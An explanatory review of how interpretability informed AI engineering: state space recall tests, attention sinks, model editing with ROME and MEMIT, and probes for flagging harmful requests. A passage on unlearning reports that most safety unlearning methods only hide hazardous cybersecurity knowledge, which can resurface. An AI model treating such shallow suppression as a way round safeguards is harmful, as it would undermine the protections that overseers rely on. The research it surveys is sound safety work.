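H3 is a state space model, a type of model that reads text in order and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. These models take little compute to run on long text but used to predict language worse than transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two artificial tests. In the induction test, a marker appears in random text and the model must later recall which token followed it. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must answer "2" when it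 sees "a" again. Fu and colleagues took the tests from work that proposed such tasks as "a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers", citing Olsson and colleagues.

Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues inferred that they lacked two abilities, remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens across the sequence, and built a layer to supply both:

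$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\bigl(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are computed from the input much as queries, keys and values are in attention. When the layer reads the "2" in "a 2", the shift part still holds "a", and the inner multiplication lets "2" into the diagonal part, which serves as long-term memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication retrieves the "2". As in the induction circuit, one part records what came before and another uses the record.

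| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

The new layer's perplexity was three points lower than that of the best earlier state space model and close to the transformer's. Fu and colleagues report that a hybrid with attention in two of its 12 layers beat the transformer by one point. But a hybrid built from Gated State Spaces, which fails the induction test, did almost as well. Performance on the recall tests therefore explains most of the gain in the pure model but very little of the gain in the hybrid.

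A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues from the same Stanford group found that the tests had been too easy (*Zoology*, 2023). They trained 17 language models to compare attention with H3 and similar designs. On average, 82 per cent of the gap between them came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair of words, although these tokens made up only 6.4 per cent of the text. At about 360 million parameters, H3's perplexity on such tokens was 4.81, compared with 1.98 for the transformer. H3 had passed the old recall test almost perfectly, but that test required only one recall per sequence, at a fixed position and with a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, so Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test that does too.

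They write that they "are inspired by and build on prior work in mechanistic interpretability". They also trace research on associative recall back to 1969, and tests much like H3's to 2014. Fu and colleagues credit their recall test to a paper from 2016. Engineers could therefore have used these tests without hearing of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues contributed a reason to believe that a skill as simple as recall matters for language modelling as a whole.

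The harder test led to Based. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, combined two cheap kinds of attention. One is exact but covers only the last 64 tokens or so. The other, linear attention, covers the whole text but replaces the exponential in the attention formula with an approximation,

$$e^{x} \approx 1 + x + \tfrac{x^2}{2},$$

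where $x$ measures how well a query matches a key. This lets the model add past tokens into a memory of fixed size. Arora and colleagues suspected that linear attention alone is too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens, which is what the first step of copying requires, so they used the short window for that. They cite Olsson and colleagues more briefly here, for attention's strength at recall and as one source of the recall test.

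| Model, about 1.3 billion parameters | Tokens generated per millisecond | Perplexity | Facts extracted from documents | Facts extracted from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.99 | 7.26 | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Based | 24.28 | 7.43 | 24.4% | 30.8% |
| Mamba | 25.69 | 7.48 | 12.9% | 25.9% |

The Based model recalled more than Mamba, the strongest rival of its kind, at nearly the same speed. Both remained far behind the transformer. A 360-million-parameter H3 model extracted under 1 per cent of the facts from documents. Arora and colleagues prove that any model that reads the text in order needs a memory that grows in proportion to the text to pass their test, so some loss is unavoidable. The proof uses communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, and doesn't depend on how transformers work inside.

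By 2026, neither design seems to have become the basis of a widely used model, but designs related to each have succeeded. Tri Dao, one of H3's inventors, later developed Mamba with Albert Gu, and Mamba's layer builds on H3's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a mechanism derived from linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the rest, a hybrid approach that had worked well for Fu and colleagues.

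### Attention sinks

Research on attention sinks paid off faster. A head turns its match scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into attention weights with the softmax function:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}.$$

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models put this spare attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. They attribute this to the first tokens being visible to nearly all later ones, which makes it easy for models to learn to use them this way.

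This explained why models collapse as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache, which happens when only the most recent tokens are kept, the obvious way to save memory on long text. If a head gives the first token a score of 5 and three others a score of 0, the first token gets 98 per cent of the attention and the others get 0.7 per cent each. Without the first token, the other three get 33 per cent each, about 50 times as much as before, and the head fills the residual stream with irrelevant information.

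Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model depended on having tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered.

Their method, StreamingLLM, follows from this:

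1. Keep the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. Keep those of the most recent tokens, and drop the oldest of these as new ones arrive.
3. Number the tokens by their place in the cache, not in the original text, so that position numbers don't keep growing.

StreamingLLM needs no retraining, and several model families ran stably with it on texts of 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the only competing method with acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. When Xiao and colleagues used it to feed Llama 2 70B a continuous stream of easy science questions, the model got 91.4 per cent right, the same as when it saw each question separately. With only recent tokens in the cache, it got 0.1 per cent right. StreamingLLM doesn't give a model a longer memory, because the model can't use tokens that have left the cache. It therefore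 suits a chatbot that has to run for days, but it can't help a model answer questions about a whole book.

Xiao and colleagues report that Nvidia, Intel and Hugging Face have built the method into their software. In a trial with 160-million-parameter models, one dedicated sink token was enough to keep streaming stable, and they recommend training future models with one.

OpenAI put a related idea into its open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head has a learned term in the denominator of the softmax:

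$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}.$$

If $s$ is 5 in the earlier example, the three irrelevant tokens get 0.7 per cent each and the rest goes to $s$. The model discards that share, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains. OpenAI cites the research on attention sinks, along with an earlier proposal by Evan Miller to add 1 to the denominator, so the research clearly influenced the design. How much the term helps is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model that lacks it. Another open model, MiMo-V2-Flash, uses the same technique, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

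The gpt-oss term may not do everything the first token does. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head moved most of its attention to them. The gpt-oss term has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but can't add anything to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss therefore still relies on very large activations at the first token, the kind that caused trouble in quantisation.

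Alibaba's Qwen team removed most of the sink by a different route. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best multiplies the output $Y$ of each head by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW).$$

An attention head can now close its gate when its output wouldn't be useful. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, whereas adding experts with twice as many extra parameters lowered it only to 5.96. Training also became more stable, and scores on a long-text benchmark rose by more than 10 points.

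Qiu and colleagues found this gate by trying the alternatives, and then analysed why it worked. They had started with a different question, why gates in an earlier design still helped after the researchers removed the feature those gates served. An engineer with enough computing power could therefore get rid of sinks without first understanding them, although training 30 variants of a large model takes far more compute than looking at attention maps. Qwen3-Next uses the gate in its full-attention layers.

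A circuit-level explanation came later still, two and a half years after StreamingLLM. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to specific learned terms, and shows that zeroing one of them, a constant added to the queries, greatly weakens the sink.

### Register tokens and retrieval heads

Image models show a similar pattern. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 2 per cent of the tokens in a large model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others, mostly in background areas with little detail. Probes showed that these tokens held little information about their own patch and a lot about the whole image, which suggests that the model was using them to store intermediate results. Adding a few blank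 tokens, called registers, and training the model again removed the abnormal vectors from the image patches. On a test of locating objects without labels, the success rate of the model DINOv2 rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent, though another model, OpenCLIP, did slightly worse. Meta kept the registers in DINOv3, its 2025 successor to DINOv2.

Retrieval heads are the attention heads that fetch facts from far back in a text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 5 per cent of heads do this. Removing them caused models to make up answers, while removing random other heads did little harm. *DuoAttention* (2024), from Guangxuan Xiao and others, shrinks the cache by keeping it in full for retrieval heads and storing only the sink tokens and the most recent tokens for all other heads. This cut memory use by a factor of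 up to 2.55 and made generation up to 2.18 times as fast, or up to 1.67 and 1.50 in models whose heads share keys and values. *DuoAttention* identifies retrieval heads by training a gate for each head, which worked better than picking heads by their attention patterns. Voita and colleagues also used training to choose which translation heads to prune.

### Was this mechanistic interpretability?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still call them ordinary debugging. Xiao and colleagues saw perplexity rise sharply, looked at where the attention went, and fixed the problem without needing a sparse autoencoder or a circuit diagram. The sceptic would say that architecture engineers have always worked this way.

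Potts, who defines interpretability broadly, would count this debugging as interpretability work. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* used a much narrower definition, under which researchers must work upwards from parts such as neurons and circuits to an algorithm people can understand. Barez and colleagues say the field's scope is still evolving, and they include much research that predates the field's name in its history. The table shows which designs would be credited to interpretability under each definition. The middle column uses the definition of mechanistic understanding given at the start.

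| Design | Reverse engineering from the parts up | Causal account of the behaviour | Any analysis of models | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Based | Yes, through the recall tests | Yes, in small models | Yes | Only through relatives |
| StreamingLLM | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Sink term in gpt-oss | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Gated attention | No | No, the explanation came afterwards | Yes | Yes |
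| Registers | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| DuoAttention | Arguably | Location only | Yes | Released as research code |

H3 and Based are the clearest successes under the narrow definition, but few people use them, and some of their tests predate the discovery of induction heads. Under Potts's definition, interpretability gets credit for everything in the table, including a gate that engineers found by comparing 30 variants.

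The causal definition is the most useful of the three, because debugging and mechanistic understanding don't exclude each other. Xiao and colleagues were debugging, but they also identified a cause in the softmax formula, used the line breaks to rule out a rival explanation, and correctly predicted that a model trained with a dedicated sink token would need no other sink. Understanding contributed to StreamingLLM even though, as the sceptic says, the field's specialised tools contributed little. The researchers decided to keep four apparently useless tokens because they knew why the model needed them.

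## Editing and erasing what a model knows

StreamingLLM changed what a model keeps in memory without changing its weights. A more ambitious use of mechanistic understanding is to edit particular weights to change a fact the model has learned. This would be useful because models go out of date. For example, a model trained before a change of prime minister will keep naming the old one. Retraining is expensive, and fine-tuning on one fact tends to change other answers too. If researchers knew where a model stores a fact, they might be able to overwrite only that fact.

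### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for that place in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
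2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

If $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the corrupted run, the effect of restoring activation $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

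Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs accounted for most of this effect. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject at the last token of its name and add memorised information about it to the residual stream. In their account, attention in later layers then carries that information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict the next token.

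### Writing one fact with ROME

To test the proposal, they tried to write a new fact into a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a store of keys and values. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations that the MLP computes when it reads the subject. The value is $Wk$, the vector that the MLP then adds to the stream. An edit has three steps:

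1. Find the subject's key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at its last token over 50 short random pieces of preceding text.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

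$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^T$ summarises the keys $K$ that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions that are common among other keys. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row.

Suppose keys and values have only two entries each. A value's first entry is its support for Seattle and its second is its support for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), other Seattle landmarks have the key (0, 1), and $W$ gives (1, 0), meaning Seattle, for both. The aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris, so $v_* = (0, 1)$. If the sample text contains the key (0, 1) four times and the key (1, 0) once, then $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 0.25)$, and the denominator is 1.25. The edit is

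$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value if the edit ignored other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), other Seattle landmarks | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
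| (1, 0), a rare key | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The other landmarks still point mainly to Seattle. An edit computed without the sample would have left them pointing about equally to both cities. The edit disturbs the rare key most, which does little harm because the model seldom uses that key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. The score combines how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original, how often it still does when the prompt is reworded, and how often its answers about similar subjects stay the same.

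| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J (6 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 25.5 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| MEND, a second network that predicts edits | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning with no limit on how much the weights could change typically also changed the answers for similar subjects. With a limit, the edit often didn't carry over to new wordings. ROME mostly avoided both problems. But locating a fact before editing it didn't guarantee success. Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method that also does this, scored only 35.6 on GPT-2 XL.

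### Thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its inventors described it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method. They built MEMIT for larger jobs. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solve for a whole batch of facts at once:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

Here $K_1$ holds the keys of all the new facts, $R$ holds the differences between the wanted and current values, and $C_0$ summarises existing keys as $C$ did. ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on the new facts to protect the old ones.

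MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT makes about a sixth of the change in each. It starts at layer 3 and works up, recomputing the activations after each layer because an edit in one layer alters the input to the next.

After 10,000 edits on CounterFact, GPT-J scored 85.8 with MEMIT and 50.3 with ROME applied one fact at a time. Fine-tuning scored 67.6, but the model could no longer write fluent text. MEMIT scored 82.0 on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to edit the 10,000 facts on GPT-J, while fine-tuning took half an hour.

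### Does the location matter?

Tracing found where the facts were, and editing there worked better than the alternatives. This looks like a clear example of understanding that leads to engineering, but the evidence connecting the two consisted of averages. Both tracing effects and editing success were, on average, highest in the middle layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If location matters, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing finds that particular fact. They applied ROME to every fact at nine different layers and measured the share of the possible improvement that each edit achieved:

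$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}.$$

Then they asked how well different kinds of information predicted the score.

| Information used to predict ROME's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| How strongly tracing pointed to that layer | 1.6% |
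| Both | 94.8% |

The tracing result adds 0.1 points once the layer is known. At layer 6, ROME's default layer for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. That alone could explain why tracing added so little. But they also tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Much of the variance was left to explain, but tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing was clearest in an artificial task they designed to resemble tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the goal.

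An edit may override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. This fits the original ROME paper's conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. More recent evidence also suggests that facts aren't each stored in a single place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

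There are two good replies to Hase and colleagues, and they make one of them themselves. Tracing did show that the last token of the subject's name matters and that MLPs play a part there, and ROME works better at that token than at others. So the location was useful at a coarse level, but it didn't help choose a layer for each fact.

The other reply is that causal tracing is only one way to locate knowledge, and immediate success is only one test of an edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports a "stark difference" in how robust edits are, depending on how the parts to train were chosen. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, found that unlearning held up better under new question formats and further training when it targeted parts with a known role in recalling facts. This is compatible with the results from Hase and colleagues, because an edit that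 merely overrides a fact can get a perfect rewrite score, and its weakness may show only when someone tries to bring the old fact back.

Some researchers have stopped using tracing to choose layers. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites Hase and colleagues as a reason to test the layers again, and uses layers 2 to 4 for MEMIT in GPT-J instead of 3 to 8. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tries to edit moral judgements, applies ROME at a software package's default layer without tracing.

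### How edits fail

Even when an edit succeeds, the model may not be able to reason from the new fact. A person who learns that a country has a new prime minister can work out which party now leads the government, but an edited model often can't. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested this with questions that need two to four steps. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5 per cent of direct questions about the new facts but only 12.5 per cent of the multi-step ones. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't teach it that Paris has the Space Needle.

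Edits also do damage as they accumulate. MEMIT inserted its 10,000 facts in one batch, but in real use corrections would arrive over months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact after another. The model slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then collapsed after about 1,400 edits. With ROME, the model collapsed sooner, and a single bad edit was more likely to disable it.

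The published success rates were also too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that three models had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the models, and asked the questions again under ordinary question-answering test conditions. For Llama 2 7B, the average success rate of six editing methods was 38.5 per cent, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96 per cent.

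Much of the gap came from a testing practice called teacher forcing, which feeds the model each word of the correct answer before it predicts the next. One test question was whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model continues with "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. The old tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so they missed any false statements that followed. The cutoff mattered most for GRACE and WISE, two newer methods that add memory to the model instead of rewriting its weights. Models edited with these methods often gave the right answer and then contradicted it or added errors.

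On the harder tests, ROME and MEMIT kept more than half their successes, while GRACE fell to about 1 per cent. But when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10 per cent.

### Repairs

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to limit the damage to other knowledge. It projects each change into a null space, meaning the set of directions that the keys to be protected don't use. In the example with the Space Needle, suppose the only key to protect is (0, 1). The edit may then act only on a key's first entry, which gives

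$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With AlphaEdit, the Space Needle still moves to Paris, and the other landmarks stay at exactly (1, 0). ROME moved them to (0.8, 0.2). In a real model, the protection can only be approximate if the protected keys have a small component in every direction. The idea comes from linear algebra and needs no new knowledge of how models recall facts. It does not help with reasoning. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-2 XL answered 9.5 per cent of multi-step questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit.

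Zhao and colleagues used circuits to attack the reasoning problem directly. They first compared how GPT-2 models answer one-step and two-step questions. The two-step questions used extra components in the middle and late layers, which a direct question left idle. An edit that changes only the stored fact doesn't touch these parts. Their method, MCircKE, therefore has four steps:

1. Chain the relevant facts into one question, such as who is head of state of the country of which the football coach Fernando Santos is a citizen.
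2. Write a matching question about someone else, such as Lionel Messi.
3. Score each connection $e$ in the model by how much it contributes to the difference between the two answers, and keep the few thousand with the highest scores.
4. Fine-tune on the new fact, but only in the weight matrices that belong to this circuit.

The score multiplies the difference in a connection's activation by an average gradient:

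$$\text{score}(e) \approx (a_e - b_e)\cdot\frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5}.$$

Here $a_e$ is the connection's activation on the original question and $b_e$ is its activation on the matching one. Each $g$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to that connection, taken at one of five evenly spaced points on the path between the two inputs. Michel and colleagues used a simpler, related formula to prune attention heads.

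| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| MEMIT | 46.8% | 8.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7% | 9.5% |
| Fine-tuning without a circuit (LoRA) | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning inside the circuit was almost twice as accurate on multi-step questions as the same kind of fine-tuning across the whole model. The comparison with ROME is less fair, because MCircKE finds its circuit with a question that already chains the facts together, which ROME doesn't get. CaKE is a more informative comparison. It fine-tunes the model on extra examples that use the new fact in several steps, so it relies on better training data instead of restricting which weights change. On the larger GPT-J, MCircKE's lead over CaKE shrank from 8.5 points to 3, with 59.3 per cent against 56.3. An engineer can therefore get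 most of the improvement over ROME without looking for the circuit, although research on circuits also influenced how CaKE's examples were written.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also help choose where to edit a model. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, used SAEs to improve Gemma 3 4B's mathematics. They fine-tuned the model on number theory and recorded the change in its weights, $\Delta W$. They then scored each layer by how specific its most specialised SAE feature was to number theory, compared with other subjects, and added $\Delta W$ only in the 14 highest-scoring layers of 34. In another version, they first projected $\Delta W$ onto the directions of the relevant features, to keep only the part related to number theory.

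| Change to the model | Accuracy in number theory | Subjects significantly improved, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| $\Delta W$ in all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| $\Delta W$ in the chosen layers, projected onto SAE features | 33.9% | 0 |
| $\Delta W$ in the chosen layers, unfiltered | 39.4% | 5 |

The projection discarded about 97 per cent of the change, and an SAE with 16 times as many features did no better. Lei and colleagues explain that SAE features are the wrong filter for $\Delta W$ because they describe patterns in activations, while $\Delta W$ describes a change in how the model computes those activations.

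The SAEs did help with choosing layers, which causal tracing failed to do for facts. A block of middle layers chosen by hand improved results in only three subjects. But raising the SAE cut-off score from 4.0 to 4.5 removed a few more layers and eliminated every significant gain, so an engineer would still have to try several cut-offs to find the right one.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval and use in practice

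ROME beat fine-tuning easily in 2022, but its lead is much smaller in the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues. The table gives success rates on the questions the models got wrong before editing, first with the wording used for the edit and then with new wording.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 61.1% / 56.0% | 56.2% / 50.3% | 56.0% / 57.6% |
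| ROME | 58.5% / 41.1% | 55.5% / 43.5% | 69.1% / 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% / 45.0% | 56.3% / 48.5% | 64.9% / 56.6% |

Fine-tuning matched ROME on two models and was well behind on the third when the original wording was used. With new wording, fine-tuning was the best of the three methods on every model. ROME did better than fine-tuning on zsRE, an older set of questions. These results are for single edits, where all methods had small side effects.

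An engineer who wants a model to use current facts can instead use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The engineer corrects a fact by changing a document. The weights stay the same, so even a thousand corrections can't damage the model, although each question needs a search and a longer prompt. Meng, Yang and Zhao and their colleagues compared editing with fine-tuning and with other editors, but not with retrieval, so their results can't show that editing is better than retrieval, which is probably its most serious competitor.

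Researchers have adopted these methods. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, *CounterMoral* and *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* all use EasyEdit, an open-source package that offers ROME, MEMIT and several competing methods in a common form. ROME is therefore a standard baseline in research, but this is weaker evidence of practical value than a company using it to correct its own product would be.

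### Hiding is not erasing

Unlearning means training a model to lose information it has learned, such as private data or knowledge that would help criminals. Overriding the old answer is enough to correct a prime minister's name, but not for unlearning, because someone may later find a way around the override.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

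That ranking comes from the models' outputs, so researchers can discover that the knowledge is still there without understanding the models' mechanisms. Examining neurons helped explain how the training had lowered the test scores without removing the knowledge. Such an explanation can lead to a better method. *Erase or Hide?* also found that common unlearning methods create neurons that suppress knowledge instead of erasing it, and proposed a form of training that discourages such neurons from forming.

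Attempts to erase knowledge using SAE-like features have had mixed results. An abstract listed by MATS, a research training programme, reports that intervening on several SAE features could remove a topic, but with side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used features to edit the weights themselves, and found this more precise and reliable than earlier ways of erasing a concept.

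Sometimes the aim is to restrict who can use a model's knowledge rather than to remove it. Knowledge of viruses can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with the company AE Studio on making such knowledge available only to trusted users.

It may be impossible to remove a skill properly once a model has been trained. The essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes two "student" models trained to give the same outputs as a model without the unwanted skill. The student that started from random weights was slow to learn the skill. The other started from weights that already contained the skill and relearned it quickly, even though its outputs had been the same. The essay's author suspects that no method will remove a skill robustly and with little compute unless it damages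 the model enough to destroy the underlying structure. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* gives some hope, since targeting the right components made relearning harder than untargeted unlearning did, but relearning may still be fairly easy.

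## Detecting and steering behaviour that is already known

Engineers often need only to detect or adjust one kind of behaviour, such as flagging requests for help with a crime or making a chatbot bring up a certain topic, without changing what the model knows. They know what to look for and can collect labelled examples, so researchers can test interpretability methods directly against prompting, fine-tuning and ordinary classifiers.

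### A detector from four examples

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, and an engineer records them at the end of four requests.

| Request | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1) | 8 |
| Harmful | (5, 3) | 12 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Harmless | (1, 4) | −1 |

The harmful activations average (4, 2) and the harmless ones average (1, 3). The difference vector is

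$$w = (4, 2) - (1, 3) = (3, -1).$$

The score of an activation $h$ is its dot product with this vector, $w \cdot h = 3h_1 - h_2$. Harmful requests score 10 on average and harmless ones score 0, so the engineer sets the threshold at 5. A new request with the activation (4, 4) scores 8, so the detector flags it.

Engineers can also use the same vector to steer the model. Subtracting it from (4, 4) gives (1, 5), which scores −2. The later layers then receive an activation that resembles those of harmless requests.

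A linear probe computes the same kind of score but finds $w$ by training. It converts the score into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and adjusts $w$ and a constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones.

The engineer needs labels and a layer to read from, and can choose the layer by trying several. The engineer doesn't need to know what the two entries mean, which parts of the model computed them or what later layers do with them. The arithmetic would be the same if the entries were counts of two words in the request.

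### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompting and fine-tuning. It tested them on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of labels for SAE features. For each concept, the supervised methods could learn from 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept.

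In the detection task, a method had to pick out new texts that contained the concept. Some texts without the concept were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in another sense, such as "bridge" for the card game. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

In the steering task, the model had to work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and writing fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

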